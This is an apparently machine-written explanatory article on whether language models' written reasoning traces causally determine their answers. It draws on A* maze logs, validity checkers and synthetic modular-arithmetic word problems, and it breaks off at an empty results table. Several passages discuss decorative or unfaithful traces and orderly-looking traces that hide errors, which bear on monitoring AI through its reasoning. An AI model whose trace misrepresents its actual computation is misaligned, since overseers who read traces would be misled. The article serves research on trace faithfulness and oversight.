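# Whether a language model's written reasoning trace causally determines its answer: tests in small formal domains

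## What it means for a written trace to determine an answer

Many language models write intermediate text, called a reasoning trace or often a chain of thought, before they answer. For example, a model may write several lines of arithmetic before answering a word problem, or list the cells it explores in a maze before giving a route. Models often answer hard problems more accurately when they write a trace first, and readers tend to take the trace as an account of how the model reached its answer. Some researchers also want to monitor AI systems by reading their traces. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) point out in *Faithfulness as Information Flow* that this is useful only when the trace reflects the computation behind the answer. Researchers can test whether a trace has any effect on the answer, and the cleanest tests use small formal domains, such as mazes and synthetic arithmetic, where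 a program can check every step.

Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, trained models to write the steps of long addition and program execution into a "scratchpad" before giving the result. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, got large models to write such steps by including a few worked examples in the prompt. They called the result an "interpretable window into the behavior of the model", but said that fully characterizing the underlying computation remained an open question. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, ran some of the first faithfulness tests by truncating traces, rewording them and inserting mistakes. Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond A\**, trained models on the logs of A* search, a standard shortest-path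 algorithm, which gave the traces exact rules. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, claimed that in gridworld mazes one can check both whether a trace follows those rules and whether it causally predicts the answer.

### How a model comes to write an answer

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits or other symbols, and computes a probability for every possible next token. A sampling procedure picks one and appends it, and the model runs again on the longer sequence. The model generates the trace and then the answer this way, so when it writes the first token of the answer, its input contains the problem and the whole trace.

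The probability of a particular trace and answer therefore splits into two factors:

P(trace, answer | problem) = P(trace | problem) × P(answer | problem, trace)

*Unveiling and Causalizing CoT* (2025) expands each factor token by token. For a trace with tokens c₁ to cₙ, the first factor is the product of the probabilities P(cᵢ | problem, c₁ … cᵢ₋₁). The second is the same kind of product over the answer's tokens, each conditioned on the problem, the full trace and the earlier answer tokens. This is the chain rule of probability, so it holds even for a model that ignores its trace, where the second factor is the same for every possible trace.

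There are good reasons to expect a model to use its trace. Nye and colleagues observe that a transformer, the usual architecture for language models, has a fixed number of layers, so a single pass through the network does a fixed amount of computation however hard the problem is. Writing out steps gives the model more passes and stores intermediate results in the text, where later passes can look them up. In their training example for 29 + 57, the scratchpad records that 9 + 7 leaves a 6 and a carry of 1, then that 2 + 5 + 1 makes 8, then the result, 86. A model that has written the carry can read it back when adding the tens digits. But the digits of 29 and 57 are still in the input, and the architecture allows the network to add them again without using the trace.

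### Two routes from problem to answer

A causal diagram of the situation has three nodes and two routes:

problem → trace → answer

problem → answer

An arrow means that changing the item on its left, with everything else fixed, can change the item on its right. The upper route passes through the trace, while the lower route, which Jia and colleagues call a shortcut, bypasses it. Both routes can operate at once, in proportions that differ between models and between problems.

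Paul, West and colleagues (2024), in *Making Reasoning Matter*, measured the two routes with causal mediation analysis, a statistical method that divides the effect of a cause into a part that runs through an intermediate variable and a part that does not. One of their problems asks whether Poseidon is similar to the god Vulcan. An altered version asks about Neptune instead, and each version has its own trace. Let Y₀₀ be the output for the original problem with its own trace, Y₁₀ the output for the altered problem with the original trace, and Y₀₁ the output for the original problem with the altered problem's trace. Then

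direct effect = E[Y₀₀ − Y₁₀]

indirect effect = E[Y₀₀ − Y₀₁]

where E is the average over problems and the outputs are scored for correctness. If a model reads the Vulcan question together with the Neptune trace and answers "yes", the trace has overridden the question, and the indirect effect grows. For GPT-4 on a set of yes-or-no questions, Paul and colleagues found an indirect effect of 40.0 percentage points and a direct effect of 22.2, so both routes mattered. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) applies the same split to hints placed in the prompt, on the reasoning that a hint can influence the answer by way of the trace even if the trace never mentions it.

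Observing what models write is a poor substitute for manipulating it. The trace comes before the answer, but, as Lanham and colleagues put it, "this sequential relationship does not imply a causal one". Both depend on the problem, so they would tend to agree even if the trace had no effect on the answer. The appendix to *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (2024) gives the general principle that different causal structures can produce the same observations and differ only under intervention. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, illustrate this with two rules for answering, one that recomputes the result from the values in the trace and one that copies a cue from elsewhere. Both give the right answer to the original task, but after someone edits a value in the trace, only the recomputing rule gives the new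 correct result.

Language models are convenient subjects for such experiments because their only input is tokens. A researcher can replace the trace with a different one, and the network will process it exactly as if it had generated those tokens itself.

### Four questions that are easy to confuse

In an invented problem, a shelf holds 4 boxes of 6 pens each and 5 loose pens, and a model is asked how many pens there are. It writes the one-line trace "4 × 6 = 24" and answers 29, which is right. We can ask four questions about this example.

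A trace is valid if a program finds that every step is legal under the rules of the procedure that produced the training traces. For the pen problem, the rule might be that each line must be a true equation built from numbers in the problem or in earlier lines. The program can check this using only the problem and the trace, without the network. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition that also requires the steps to be consistent with one another and with the conclusion.

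Testing whether training on traces raises accuracy requires at least two models, one trained with traces and a solution-only model trained on problems and answers alone. When Nye and colleagues fine-tuned models to evaluate polynomials, the model trained with a scratchpad got 50.7% right and the one trained without got 31.8%.

A model's answer causally depends on its trace if changing the trace changes the answer while the problem stays fixed. Suppose we replace 24 with 34 in the pen trace but don't change the problem. A model that adds 5 to the number in its trace will now answer 39, while a model that works from the problem will answer 29 again. In terms of the factorization, causal dependence means that P(answer | problem, trace) varies with the trace for a fixed problem.

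Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. It contrasts this with plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation.

Small changes to the pen example show how the four differ. Suppose the trace reads "4 + 6 = 24" and the model still gives the correct answer, 29. A checker rejects that line, but if changing 24 to 34 changes the answer to 39, the invalid trace is causing the correct answer. Now suppose the trace reads "4 × 6 = 24", which is valid, and the same edit leaves the answer at 29. This trace doesn't affect the answer, so it is "decorative rather than functional", in the terms of *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026).

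Training on traces can raise accuracy whether or not the model's answers depend on the traces it writes. Practice at predicting an intermediate product, such as 24, could train a network to compute products in its own layers, so that it no longer needs to read them from the trace. Such a model would be more accurate than one trained only on solutions, yet editing its trace would not change its answer. On very easy problems, a model trained only on solutions can already get everything right, so traces add no accuracy, but a model trained to write them may still copy its answers from them.

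A trace can be unfaithful even when it is valid and the answer depends on it. Suppose the network gets 24 by doubling 6 twice, writes "4 × 6 = 24", and then adds 5 to the written number. The trace passes the edit test, but the line misdescribes how the network got 24. A trace can also be faithful and wrong, as Nwadike and colleagues note. If the network computes 4 × 6 as 25, writes 25 and answers 30, the trace accurately records a mistaken computation.

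Researchers disagree about whether a trace is faithful if it matches the model's internal computation but has no influence on the answer. Lanham and colleagues allow that it could be, because reasoning written after the model has settled on a conclusion may still correctly describe how the model reached it. Jia and colleagues are stricter and require three properties.

- Sufficiency: the trace leaves little uncertainty about the answer, so the entropy H(answer | trace) is low.
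- Completeness: once the trace is known, the problem adds almost no further information about the answer, so the conditional mutual information I(problem; answer | trace) is close to zero.
- Necessity: perturbing the trace changes the answer.

Jia and colleagues describe the three properties as logically independent. The pen trace shows how necessity can hold alone, since a model may depend on the written 24 even though the 5 loose pens needed to get from 24 to 29 appear only in the problem. Necessity is also the only one of the three that they say can't be read off transcripts, because it requires an intervention. On this account, faithfulness requires causal dependence and a good deal more.

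It is also the hardest of the four to establish. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) explains that nobody observes the decision process directly, so researchers rely on proxies that make different assumptions and whose results can vary across tasks and models. Even an exact validity checker does not solve this problem. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), which uses synthetic school arithmetic with a known structure, cautions that an invalid trace does not show that no useful reasoning took place inside the network.

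### Ablation and the two kinds of intervention

An ablation removes all or part of the trace and measures how much performance drops. In an early ablation, Wei and colleagues had the model give its answer before its reasoning, so the trace could not affect the answer. Accuracy was about the same as with no reasoning. A model that has always written a trace before answering may do badly without one simply because the input is unfamiliar, so ablations need some care.

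In an intervention, the researcher sets the trace to a chosen value instead of observing what the model produces. The term covers two quite different experiments.

One kind of intervention changes a finished trace and leaves the trained network's parameters θ fixed. The researcher gives the network the same problem with trace c and then with trace c′, and compares P_θ(answer | problem, c) with P_θ(answer | problem, c′). The comparison shows whether this trained model uses the difference between the two traces when it answers.

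A study normally reports how often the answer responded correctly to the edit, and that rate depends on which problems the study counts. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 problems correctly, and its answer responds to an edit in 60 of those 80 cases and in 5 of the other 20. The rate is 65% over all problems but 75% over those answered correctly. Pan and Pan show that this gap always equals the covariance between responding and being correct, divided by the share of correct answers. In their main run of 1,000 arithmetic tasks with the language model GLM-5.3, counting only correct answers inflated the rate by 7.4 percentage points. They recommend including every trace whenever a program can compute the right answer to the edited task, as it can in small formal domains.

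The other kind of intervention acts on the training data. The researcher replaces the traces in a training set D to make a new set D′, trains a second network on it, and compares the accuracy of the two networks. In the best-known version, the new set contains swapped traces, which are well formed but belong to different problems. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, call this "a causal intervention", and it is one. But they change the training set and measure the accuracy of a different network, so the result shows what a model needs to learn the task.

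Neither result implies the other. Suppose one model learned the pen problems from correct traces and another learned them from swapped ones, so that the second writes "7 × 3 = 21" before answering 29. The second model must get the 24 from the problem in some other way, because the 24 is not in its trace. If the two models are equally accurate, valid traces were not needed to learn the task. The first model may still be adding 5 to the 24 it has written, and only an edit to that 24 would reveal this. Such an edit could show that the first model depends on its trace, but not that it had to learn the task that way.

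For their 2025 claim about gridworlds, Valmeekam and colleagues used a program to check whether traces were valid, and they varied the traces in the training data. In their main experiments, they did not edit a finished trace and record what the trained model then answered, so they did not measure whether a maze model's answer depends on the trace it has just written.

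## Setting up a task and a program that checks the traces

A program can check a trace only if someone has defined in advance what each line means. Nobody has done this for the traces of large reasoning models. Valmeekam and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek's R1, which can respond to a simple query with dozens of pages of natural language. Much of that text is ambiguous, and outsiders cannot inspect R1's training data. Researchers who want exact answers therefore train small models from scratch on tasks they built.

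### What the task has to provide

A suitable task has five properties.

- The problem is symbolic, so a program can read it without interpreting English. A maze, for example, is just a start, a goal and a list of wall cells.
- A known procedure solves every problem and can log its own steps. The log serves as the training trace, and the procedure supplies the rules for judging validity.
- Each line of the trace has exactly one reading.
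- The researchers know everything the model has trained on. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, explain why this matters: a model pretrained on internet text may already have met almost the same question with different numbers, and then nobody can tell whether it learned to solve such problems or memorized a template.
- A program can judge the answer without looking at the trace. If the score for the answer depended on the trace, a right answer after a faulty trace could never show up in the results.

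### The maze task

Mazes can have all five properties. Valmeekam and colleagues (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2026) use a 30 × 30 grid of free cells and walls. The model receives the start, the goal and the walls as tokens and has to produce a plan of moves up, down, left and right. A plan is correct if every move goes from a free cell to an adjacent free cell and the last move ends on the goal, even if a shorter plan exists.

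The researchers also want test mazes that differ from the training mazes in a controlled way, so they use five different programs to place the walls. Three of these produce mazes without loops:

- Wilson's algorithm walks at random from an unvisited cell, erasing any loop it makes, until it meets the part of the maze that already exists. It repeats this until it has included every cell. All possible loop-free mazes on a 15 × 15 lattice are equally likely to come out, and the researchers embed the result in the 30 × 30 grid.
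- Kruskal's algorithm treats each cell as a separate region and removes walls between unconnected regions in random order. Its mazes tend to have short connections and many dead ends.
- Randomized depth-first search carves a path until it gets stuck, then backs up to a place where it can branch off. This gives long corridors with few junctions.

In a loop-free maze, only one route connects any two cells unless the traveler doubles back. The other two generators allow loops, so several routes may lead to the goal:

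- Drunkard's Walk starts with solid wall and lets a random walk carve out cells until it has removed a set share of them. The result looks like a cave, with open chambers and looping corridors.
- The Searchformer-style generator picks a wall density between 30% and 50% and places that many walls at random. It then picks a start and a goal, runs A* search, and discards any maze that is unsolvable, trivial or a duplicate.

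Valmeekam and colleagues trained some models on Wilson mazes and others on Searchformer-style mazes, and tested each model on 1,000 mazes of each kind. For a model trained on Wilson mazes, Kruskal and depth-first mazes are a fairly mild change. The cave-like mazes are a bigger change because they contain loops, which Wilson mazes do not.

### A* search and its log

A* works outward from the start and keeps two lists. The open list holds cells that it has found but not yet explored from, and the closed list holds cells that it has finished with. Every cell n gets a score

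f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the number of moves from the start to n along the best route found so far, and h(n) is an estimate of the number of moves still to go. In the maze task h is the Manhattan distance, |x − x_goal| + |y − y_goal|, which is how many moves the rest of the trip would take if there were no walls.

At each step, A* takes the cell with the lowest f from the open list and moves it to the closed list. If that cell is the goal, A* follows the route back to the start and returns it as the plan. Otherwise it adds the cell's new free neighbors to the open list, and if a neighbor is already there with a higher g, it lowers that g. One move costs 1 and can't reduce the Manhattan distance by more than 1, so h(n) ≤ 1 + h(n′) for any two neighboring cells n and n′. This makes the heuristic consistent, which guarantees that A* returns a shortest plan.

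The log has two kinds of line. A* writes "create x y cG cH" when it adds a cell to the open list and "close x y cG cH" when it moves one to the closed list. Here x and y are the cell's coordinates, and G and H are the values of g and h. The prefix c distinguishes costs from coordinates, so "3" and "c3" are different tokens.

Consider a 3 × 3 maze with its start at (0,0), its goal at (2,0) and a wall at (1,0), directly between them. The first coordinate counts columns from the left and the second counts rows from the bottom. The full log is:

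```
create 0 0 c0 c2
close 0 0 c0 c2
create 0 1 c1 c3
close 0 1 c1 c3
create 0 2 c2 c4
create 1 1 c2 c2
close 1 1 c2 c2
create 1 2 c3 c3
create 2 1 c3 c1
close 2 1 c3 c1
create 2 2 c4 c2
create 2 0 c4 c0
close 2 0 c4 c0
```

and the plan is (0,0), (0,1), (1,1), (2,1), (2,0).

From the start, A* can only go up, because (1,0) is a wall. After closing (0,1), it can choose between (0,2), with f = 2 + 4 = 6, and (1,1), with f = 2 + 2 = 4, so it closes (1,1). The side cells (1,2) and (2,2) also have f = 6, and A* reaches the goal without closing either. A* then recovers the plan by working backward from the goal, (2,0). It created (2,0) just after closing (2,1), (2,1) just after closing (1,1), and so on back to the start.

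Even this tiny maze has more than one correct log, because A* can create a cell's neighbors in any order. Closing each of (0,1), (1,1) and (2,1) adds two cells, which can appear in either order, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 correct logs. A good checker has to accept all of them.

### Earlier models trained on search logs

This log format comes from Lehnert and colleagues, who trained models on mazes and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which a worker pushes boxes onto docks. They made two versions of the maze data. In one, A* broke ties and ordered neighbors by a fixed rule, so each maze had one correct log, and they counted a response as correct only if it matched that log and plan token for token. In the other, A* broke ties at random. For this version, they sampled 64 responses per maze and counted the maze as solved if any response contained an optimal plan, regardless of its trace.

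Exact matching marks the whole response wrong if any token is wrong, and scoring only the plan leaves the trace unchecked. Neither method can therefore detect a correct plan that follows a faulty trace.

Lehnert and colleagues produced the model they call Searchformer in a later stage of the work, on Sokoban puzzles. They sampled many responses to each training puzzle, kept those that reached an optimal plan with a shorter trace than the original, and fine-tuned the model on them. After several rounds, it needed fewer search steps than the A* program that had produced its first training data. They say it no longer imitates A*, so the rules of A* are a poor standard for judging its traces.

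*Stream of Search (SoS)* (Gandhi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) uses the number game Countdown, in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Its traces record the whole search, including dead ends. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) uses the same format and gives an example with the numbers 2, 3 and 5 and the target 10. The search first tries 2 × 5 = 10, but the 3 must still be used, and neither 10 + 3 nor 10 − 3 gives 10. It backtracks and tries 2 × 3 = 6, which also fails because neither 6 + 5 nor 6 − 5 gives 10. It then tries 2 + 3 = 5 and reaches the target with 5 + 5 = 10.

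Gandhi and colleagues trained a model with 250 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 of these records. They generated the records with 12 search strategies, and only about 57% of the records reached the target. A program could check the arithmetic, and they found about two arithmetic errors per trace. But the records mixed strategies and left out the estimates that guided each one, so there was no single rule for which step should come next. They also counted a problem as solved if the correct path appeared anywhere in the trace, so they could not score the answer and the trace separately.

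In *Dualformer*, Su, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) removed parts of the Searchformer maze traces during training so that the model could answer with a short trace or none. The first of four levels of removal dropped every close line, the second also dropped the costs, the third also dropped 30% of the create lines at random, and the fourth dropped the whole trace. For mazes, the model saw a complete trace only 45% of the time. At test time, a single token after the problem determines whether the model writes a trace or goes straight to the plan. Su and colleagues scored the plans regardless of the traces. A trace without close lines breaks the rules of A*, so a checker for those rules would reject much of what this model learned to write.

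### The maze model

Valmeekam and colleagues wanted to judge the trace and the plan separately in every response. They used the architecture of Qwen2.5 0.5B, a small open language model, and replaced its vocabulary with 944 tokens made for the maze task, which cut the model from 500 million parameters to about 380 million. They started from random weights and trained the model on 500,000 mazes, each with its A* log and a correct plan. Because the logs are long, they gave the model a context of 32,000 tokens.

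They also wrote their own version of A* so that they could be sure every trace in the normal training set was correct. They had found incorrect traces in fewer than 1% of the training examples behind the Searchformer models, but a model trained on incorrect traces might produce an invalid one simply because it had learned to.

### Replaying a log

The checker treats a trace as a log of an A* run. It first checks that the whole trace parses into create and close lines. Then it executes the lines in order on its own open and closed lists, stopping at the first illegal step. If the log reaches the goal, the checker extracts the plan from it and compares that plan with the one the model wrote. The checker tests for seven possible errors.

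| Error | What triggers it |
|---|---|
| Parsing error | Some of the text doesn't form a proper create or close line |
| Wall exploration | A line names a wall cell |
| Invalid neighbor | A create line names a cell that isn't next to the last closed cell |
| Already closed | A line tries to close a cell that is already closed |
| Not in open list | A close line names a cell that isn't on the open list |
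| Goal not reached | The log ends before the goal is closed |
| Trace–plan mismatch | The model's plan differs from the one in the log |

The 3 × 3 log passes all of these checks, but small changes can make it fail. For example, if the model adds the line "create 1 0 c1 c1" right after closing the start, the checker reports wall exploration because (1,0) is a wall. It does so even though the line is well formed, (1,0) is next to the start, and both cost values are what A* would compute for that cell.

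Suppose the model leaves out "create 1 1 c2 c2" but still writes "close 1 1 c2 c2". The checker looks for (1,1) on the open list and doesn't find it. The omission also affects later lines, which continue the search from a cell that was never opened. Valmeekam and colleagues therefore report only the first error in each trace, so that one mistake isn't counted several times.

Finally, suppose the log is perfect but the model writes the plan (0,0), (0,1), (0,2), (1,2), (2,2), (2,1), (2,0). This route goes around the outside of the maze and takes six moves instead of four. Every move is legal and the last one reaches the goal, so the plan is correct. But it differs from the plan in the log, so the checker reports a mismatch. The response counts as a right answer with an invalid trace, even though the log has no errors.

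### What the maze checker lets through

The seven errors don't cover everything A* requires, because none of them concerns the order in which the log closes cells. For example, a log could create and then close each cell on the outside route in turn, from (0,0) up to (0,2), across to (2,2) and down to (2,0), and then give that route as its plan. Every cell is free, each is next to the one before, and the plan matches the log, so no listed error applies. But A* would not have produced this log. After closing (0,1), it would have created (1,1) and closed it before (0,2), because (1,1) has the lower score.

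None of the listed errors concerns the cost values either. For example, the line "create 0 1 c9 c9" parses correctly and names a legal cell, although both cost values are wrong. Failing to create every free neighbor of a closed cell isn't a listed error either. Valmeekam and colleagues say that they don't check the traces or the plans for optimality.

In this study, a valid trace records a legal search that reaches the goal, but not necessarily the search A* would have done. A model could produce a valid trace without having learned to pick the cell with the lowest f-value. An invalid verdict is more informative, because it means that the response broke a basic rule or that its plan didn't match its log. A checker that enforced all of A* would still reject those traces, and possibly others.

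A legal log that reaches the goal always contains a correct plan. The mismatch rule requires the model's own plan to match the one in the log, so any response that passes all seven checks must also have a correct plan. A count can include valid traces followed by wrong plans only if it leaves out the mismatch rule.

A program can also check traces written in English. In a side experiment, Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned a larger pretrained model, Qwen3-8B, on A* logs written as English sentences. Each sentence recorded a node joining the open or closed list, along with its coordinates and costs. The wording never varied, so they could build the same kind of checker. However, they could not control the model's earlier training, which they note may have included mazes.

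### Word problems with a known structure

School arithmetic can meet the same requirements if a program writes the problems. Ye and colleagues created iGSM as a synthetic counterpart to GSM8K, a widely used set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems. Their generator starts with a hierarchy, such as schools that contain classrooms that contain backpacks. It randomly chooses which quantities depend on which others, writes one English sentence for each stated quantity, shuffles the sentences and adds a question. The problems don't rely on common sense, such as knowing that a burning candle gets shorter.

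All arithmetic is modulo 23, which means that each result is replaced by its remainder after division by 23. For example, 21 + 18 is 39, which becomes 16. This keeps the numbers small, so a model's errors are less likely to come from arithmetic with large numbers.

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, which Puduppully and colleagues released in September 2026, illustrates the format with a problem about a salt marsh. The problem gives four facts:

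- Each manatee has as many salivary glands as each salt marsh has manatees.
- Each manatee has 18 ilea (the ileum is part of the gut).
- Each estuary has 2 walruses.
- Each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than each manatee has ilea.

The question is how many organs a salt marsh has. A correct trace defines one quantity per sentence and gives each a letter.

| Quantity | Letter | Computation (modulo 23) |
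|---|---|---|
| Manatee's Ileum | w | 18 |
| Salt Marsh's Manatee | A | 3 + w = 3 + 18 = 21 |
| Manatee's Salivary Glands | Q | A = 21 |
| Manatee's Organs | m | Q + w = 21 + 18 = 16 |
| Salt Marsh's Organs | z | A × m = 21 × 16 = 14 |

The walruses are a distraction. The last two quantities in the table do not appear in the problem, so the model has to work them out from the hierarchy. The number of organs in a manatee is its ilea plus its salivary glands, and the number in a marsh is the number of manatees times the organs in each.

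The generator stores this as a dependency graph, with an arrow from each quantity to every quantity computed from it. In this example, the arrows run from w to A and m, from A to Q and z, from Q to m, and from m to z. A trace has to compute each quantity after the ones it depends on, and only one order works here. The number of operations measures how hard a problem is, and this one has five.

Puduppully and colleagues followed the training recipe of Ye and colleagues. They trained GPT-2-style models with 124 million parameters from scratch on problems with at most 15 operations. The generator made 512 new problems for each of 100,000 training steps, or about 51 million in all. They then tested the models on problems of the same size and on harder ones with 20 to 23 operations. Memorizing solution patterns would not help a model much, since Ye and colleagues estimate that problems with 15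 operations have at least 7 billion patterns, even ignoring the numbers, names and sentence order.

### Checking the arithmetic traces

Ye and colleagues already had a program that checked the calculations and dependencies in a solution as well as its final answer. But they counted a solution as correct only if all of these were right, so their accuracy figures, like exact matching in the maze task, cannot show how often a right answer follows a faulty trace. Puduppully and colleagues judge the two separately. Their program compares the answer with the true value, and it calls the trace valid if it parses and passes four checks:

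- every letter that the trace uses has an earlier definition;
- each definition uses exactly the inputs that the dependency graph prescribes;
- the arithmetic is right modulo 23;
- the trace ends by defining the quantity in the question.

The checker tests whether each step uses the right quantities as inputs, not just the right values. Suppose the model computes the manatee's organs as A + w instead of Q + w. A and Q are both 21, so the result is still 16 and the final answer is still 14. But the checker rejects the trace, because A is the number of manatees in a marsh and the step should use Q, the number of salivary glands in a manatee.

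This is arguably too strict, because the checker rejects some traces whose reasoning a person would call correct. Q equals A in the problem, so replacing Q with A is sound algebra, and a teacher might well accept it. The checker treats this substitution the same way as a mistake that gives the right number by luck. In one trace from the same study, the model had to find 7 more than the number of an owl's organs, but it added 7 to the number of the owl's cells. Both numbers happened to be 0.

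A model is also much more likely to get an iGSM answer right by luck than a maze plan with dozens of moves. An iGSM answer can take only 23 values, and they are not equally common. Multiplying by 0 gives 0, so a 0 early in a problem often carries through to the end. A model that always answered 0 would be right about 15% of the time.

Puduppully and colleagues divide the failures into two groups. A syntactic failure is visible in the trace alone. The trace may not parse, it may use a letter it never defined, or it may contain a wrong equation. A semantic failure appears only when someone compares the trace with the problem. A step may use the wrong input or define a quantity that the problem doesn't contain. One model defined the number of Deliveroo services in "Historic Downtown", although the problem lists none there.

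The maze errors split in a similar way. Closing a cell that was never opened and jumping between cells that aren't adjacent are both visible in the log alone, but detecting a move through a wall requires checking the log against the maze. This matters for monitoring because a trace with a semantic failure can look orderly.

The arithmetic checker also misses some errors, because it doesn't check which operation combines the inputs. If the model multiplied Q and w instead of adding them, it would write 21 × 18 = 10, which is true modulo 23. It would then get 21 × 10 = 3 for the marsh. Every letter has a definition, every step uses the prescribed inputs and every equation holds, so the trace counts as valid, although the answer should be 14.

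Real traces contain errors of this kind. One problem asked for the total number of bones in an anteater area that housed geckos, crocodiles and lizards. The right method is to multiply the number of each animal by its bones and add the results, which gives 2 × 6 + 7 × 0 + 1 × 8 = 20. The model used all six numbers, but it multiplied the 7 crocodiles by the lizard's 8 bones and the 1 lizard by the crocodile's 0. That gave 22, and the checker passed the trace. Mispaired products like these account for all 20 of the valid traces with wrong answers that Puduppully and colleagues found at 15 operations. If a wrong operation happens to give the right number, the checker can also pass a faulty trace with a right answer, and it would then count too few invalid traces.

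## Counting right answers that follow invalid traces

In the simplest measurement, which requires no intervention, researchers give a trained model a set of test problems, mark each answer right or wrong and each trace valid or invalid, and count the four combinations. If the model finds its answers by carrying out the procedure in its training traces, valid traces should mostly come with right answers and invalid traces with wrong ones, so right answers after invalid traces need another explanation. The models had few or no invalid traces to imitate, because the training traces were all correct except for fewer than 1% of those used to train the original Searchformer models.

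### Correct plans in mazes

When Valmeekam and colleagues tested their Wilson-trained model on new Wilson mazes, 79.9% of its plans were correct, and 97.7% of those correct plans followed a valid trace. So 78.1% of all responses (0.799 × 0.977) had both a correct plan and a valid trace, and only 1.8% had a correct plan after an invalid trace.

The link was looser for the model trained on Searchformer-style mazes. This model was tested on all five kinds of maze, and the last column in the table is the product of the other two.

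| Test mazes | Correct plans | Valid traces among correct plans | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 40.8% | 89.0% | 36.3% |
| Kruskal | 44.6% | 93.0% | 41.5% |
| Depth-first | 19.9% | 85.4% | 17.0% |
| Drunkard's Walk | 62.1% | 85.2% | 52.9% |
| Searchformer-style | 56.2% | 81.1% | 45.6% |

On the mazes it was trained for, the model gave correct plans after invalid traces in 10.6% of its responses. The lowest validity figure in the table is for these familiar mazes. That doesn't fit the pattern Kambhampati and colleagues describe, in which validity and correctness are only loosely correlated, especially outside the training distribution. One possible reason is that the model solved only the easier mazes of the unfamiliar kinds.

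When Valmeekam and colleagues grouped mazes by difficulty, the share of correct plans with valid traces fell from 93.2% in the easiest group to 51.8% in the hardest. However, harder mazes also need longer traces, and a single illegal line makes a whole trace invalid. Suppose each line has a 1 in 1,500 chance of being illegal, independently of the others. A trace of 110 lines would then be valid about 93% of the time, and one of 1,000 lines about 51% of the time. If the hardest mazes need traces nine times as long as the easiest, length alone could explain the whole decline, even with the same error rate per line.

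The appendix reports a second training run of the Searchformer-style model, but its validity figures may be mislabeled. On Wilson mazes, it gives 43.3% correct plans and 42.6% validity, and it labels the second number as validity within correct plans, as in the first run. Under that label, a different random seed lowered validity from 89.0% to 42.6%. But on all five kinds of maze, the validity figure is slightly below the plan accuracy, as it would be if both were shares of all responses. For example, it is 43.6% against 44.3% on Kruskal mazes and 58.9% against 64.9% on Searchformer-style ones. If so, validity among correct plans is 98.4% on Wilson mazes (42.6 divided by 43.3) and 90.8% on Searchformer-style mazes, and the second run shows a tighter link than the first.

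An earlier version of the study trained the model on 50,000 Wilson mazes instead of 500,000 and used a stricter checker, which also rejected any trace that closed a cell while another open cell had a lower f-value. The model solved only 50.1% of new Wilson mazes, but 95.2% of its correct plans followed valid traces. So on Wilson mazes, the model seems to have learned A*'s rule for choosing the next cell, not just how to write a legal search. It solved 25 of 1,000 Drunkard's Walk mazes, and only one of those 25 plans followed a valid trace.

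Among results with a sizable number of correct plans, the gap between correct plans and valid traces is widest for Qwen3-8B, the larger pretrained model, which was fine-tuned on A* logs written as English sentences. On the three kinds of loop-free maze, it solved at least 99% of the problems, and every correct plan followed a valid trace. On Drunkard's Walk mazes, it solved 53.4%, but only 33.7% of those correct plans followed valid traces, so about 35% of all its responses to these mazes were correct plans after invalid traces. Before fine-tuning, the model already solved 14.5% of the Drunkard's Walk mazes, so at least some of its ability to find routes did not come from A* logs.

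Valmeekam and colleagues also applied their checker to the original Searchformer maze models, which have between 15 million and 175 million parameters. They averaged the results over five runs of 6,400 responses each, and models of all sizes produced a significant number of correct plans after invalid traces. Unlike the Qwen models, these models have one part that reads the maze and another that writes the response, so the effect isn't limited to the Qwen architecture.

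### Where maze traces first go wrong

Each percentage below is the share of all responses, whether the answer was right or wrong, in which a given error was the first in the trace. All the percentages are multiples of 0.02%, or one response in 5,000, so they probably pool the five test sets of 1,000 mazes each.

| First error | Wilson-trained model | Searchformer-style model |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing error | 35.76% | 31.12% |
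| Closed a cell not on the open list | 10.24% | 18.00% |
| Plan doesn't match the log | 8.24% | 6.72% |
| Wall exploration | 2.98% | 3.34% |
| Goal not reached | 0.14% | 0.78% |
| Already closed | 0.04% | 0.24% |
| Invalid neighbor | 0.00% | 0.08% |
| No error | 42.60% | 39.72% |

Parsing errors are by far the most common, although every training log was well formed. Some may come from logs that hit the context limit mid-line. The generated logs almost never contain moves between non-adjacent cells, and they rarely show the same cell being closed twice.

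The 8.24% of mismatches are the most interesting for causation, because the model wrote a legal log containing a correct plan and then gave a different plan. Valmeekam and colleagues take this as evidence of "a lack of faithfulness" between the trace and the answer.

Most of these 412 or so responses probably ended in wrong plans. Three of the five test sets have no loops, so once the trace contains the one direct route, any other plan is wrong unless it doubles back. In most of the mismatches, then, the model failed to reproduce a correct route that was in its trace, rather than reaching a right answer without the trace's help.

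That failure shows that the model doesn't always copy its plan exactly from the log, but it may still use the log. A model that miscopies one cell of the log would produce a mismatch, and so would one that computes the plan separately. To tell these cases apart, we would need to know how the wrong plans differ from the logged ones and whether they change when the log does.

### Longer arithmetic problems

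In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye and colleagues reported that models trained on iGSM problems with up to 15 operations could solve longer ones, which is called length generalization. They counted only fully correct solutions and took this result as evidence that the models had learned to reason. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully and colleagues scored answers and traces separately on 4,096 problems at each length.

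| Operations | Valid trace, right answer | Invalid trace, right answer | Valid trace, wrong answer | Invalid trace, wrong answer | Invalid traces among right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
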